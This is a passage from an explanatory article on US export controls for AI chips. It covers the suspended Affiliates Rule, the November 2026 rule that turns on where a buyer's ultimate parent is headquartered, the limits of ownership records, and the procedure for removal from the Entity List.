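The restriction also applies only to foreign companies, so it would not have extended Inspur's restrictions to Aivres, the Californian company with links to Inspur, even if Inspur had owned all of it.

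The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. The government suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce.

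In early December 2026, the older rule still applies. Quillbrook does not need a licence just because of its owners, but it may need one for other reasons, such as the type of chip or the country. The bureau encourages exporters to check that goods sold to an affiliate won't end up with the listed company. Companies may hesitate to sign long contracts with firms like Quillbrook, because the newer rule will return in January unless the government acts again.

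### The headquarters of the ultimate parent

The November 2026 rule on AI chips also made the location of a buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain, legally important. The rule's licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil took effect on 19 November. It does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but the exporter has to report these exempt sales. The rule is in force while the government accepts comments until 19 January 2027, and the Commerce secretary can add more countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

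Two companies in the same Malaysian business park could now order identical servers and face different rules:

| Buyer's location | Headquarters of its ultimate parent | Licence for restricted AI chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Malaysia | Yes, because of the country |
| Malaysia | United States | No, if the exporter meets the reporting rules |
| Malaysia | China | Yes |
| Germany | Germany | Generally no |
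| Germany | China | Yes, because of the parent |

The two German buyers differ only in their parent company. An exporter that mistook a Chinese parent for a German one could break the law even if it was right about the chips and the delivery address.

The ultimate parent's location also matters under the rule's separate test for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure that US chip rules use. That is roughly 760 H100 chips. The threshold can apply to several linked data centres together. Data centres already above it when the rule came out have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

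The test of where a parent company is headquartered works better when the owner is a company than when the owner is a person. If Mr Ren lived in Shenzhen and secretly owned Tidewell, Tidewell would have no parent company. Officials might argue that its real headquarters was wherever Ren ran it from, but they could not settle the question from a register that lists a service provider's office. However, sellers must also check for Chinese control, so a seller that learned about Ren would have to take his ownership into account.

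The exception for American buyers has a gap, because the United States collects little information about who owns its companies. In *Treasury repeals ownership reporting rules for US companies*, Fitzgerald (2026) reported in August 2026 that the Treasury had repealed the requirement for American companies to report their owners, which it had already stopped applying in 2025. A smuggler could form a company in Delaware, give it a small office and use it as the parent of a Malaysian buyer. The exporter would then have to decide whether that office was really a headquarters. The exporter's report would at least give Commerce the name of a company to investigate, which may discourage some smugglers.

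### Closed records and the seller's right to ask

Exporters argue that rules like these require them to find information that governments keep secret. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the US chip industry by revenue, made this argument against the Affiliates Rule in October 2025. Ownership records in some countries are closed, incomplete or deliberately misleading. Screening services use different data and can disagree about who owns a customer, so two honest exporters could reach opposite conclusions. The association also warned that some countries might treat checks on military customers as espionage.

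Much of what the association says is correct, though it has an interest in lighter rules. None of the four jurisdictions covered earlier lets the public search its beneficial-owner records. The bureau acknowledged that little ownership information may be available when a listed company is privately held, but replied that exporters should already be checking ownership to comply with Treasury sanctions, which have a similar 50% test.

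The bureau predicted that extending the Entity List would lead to about 170 extra licence applications a year, while the association thought the rule would restrict thousands of additional companies, possibly tens of thousands. Both could be right, since many of those companies may never buy American goods. Exporters may also drop doubtful customers instead of applying for licences, so the number of applications could understate the lost trade.

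But a seller doesn't have to rely on public records. It can refuse to ship until the buyer produces documents that no outsider can see. Before selling to Larkmoor, for example, it could ask for:

- the shareholder list of Corran, Larkmoor's parent in the British Virgin Islands
- any agreement under which someone holds shares for another person
- bank records that show who is paying for the servers
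- a lease and a power contract for the place where they will run

A journalist would need a leak or a cooperative source to get any of these. The association suggests that company certifications and contract clauses should count as evidence when a customer's ownership changes.

The buyer chooses what to hand over, so the documents may be false. They are still useful because some can be checked with a bank or landlord, and prosecutors can use a signed lie as evidence. If the suppliers in the Singapore server-fraud case had not asked who would use the servers, prosecutors might have had no statement on which to base charges.

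The objection is strongest for cheap goods sold in large volumes. The association says the Affiliates Rule would mostly affect products with few or no other controls. A distributor with 50,000 customers can't read trust deeds before selling each of them ordinary components. It can reasonably do so for a $10 million server order, where a week of a lawyer's time would be a tiny share of the price, so closed registers are a weaker excuse for not checking ownership in the largest AI chip deals than in smaller sales.

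Asking for documents doesn't help if the seller is part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege of Brian Raymond in the Janford case. It can also fail if the buyer's supporters inside the manufacturer prepare the paperwork. Someone independent, such as a bank or an export-control official, would then have to examine the deal.

### Removal from the Entity List

A company that believes its listing is wrong can write to the End-User Review Committee. According to the bureau's FAQs, the request must be in English, explain why the committee should remove or change the entry, and include supporting documents. The bureau estimates that a request takes about 15 hours to prepare, though a company with a complicated ownership dispute would probably need much longer.

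The committee has 30 days to review a request, but the bureau examines it first, and the FAQs set no time limit for that stage. The company stays on the list in the meantime. The decision is final, and if the request succeeds, the company comes off the list only when the government publishes the change.

The committee adds companies to the list by majority vote but can remove them only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company listed even if all the others think the listing was a mistake.

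Company records are most useful to a suspected company when officials have confused it with another of the same name. It can send its registration number, old filings and its directors' identity numbers. A company suspected of having a hidden owner can show who paid for its shares and who receives its dividends, but it can't easily prove that no secret agreement exists, and disproving a future risk is even harder.

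If the Affiliates Rule returns, a company it covers can ask the committee to exclude it from its owner's entry. It could also persuade the listed owner to sell enough shares that the rule no longer applies, which might be quicker.

A company that a seller has refused has no official decision to appeal. If the problem is a similar name or address, the company can send the seller its registration documents, and the seller can ask the bureau for an opinion. But the seller may prefer another customer and doesn't have to explain why.

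Removal from the list lifts only the restrictions that came with the listing. A Singapore company that wins removal would still need a licence for restricted AI chips under the November 2026 rule, unless its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States.
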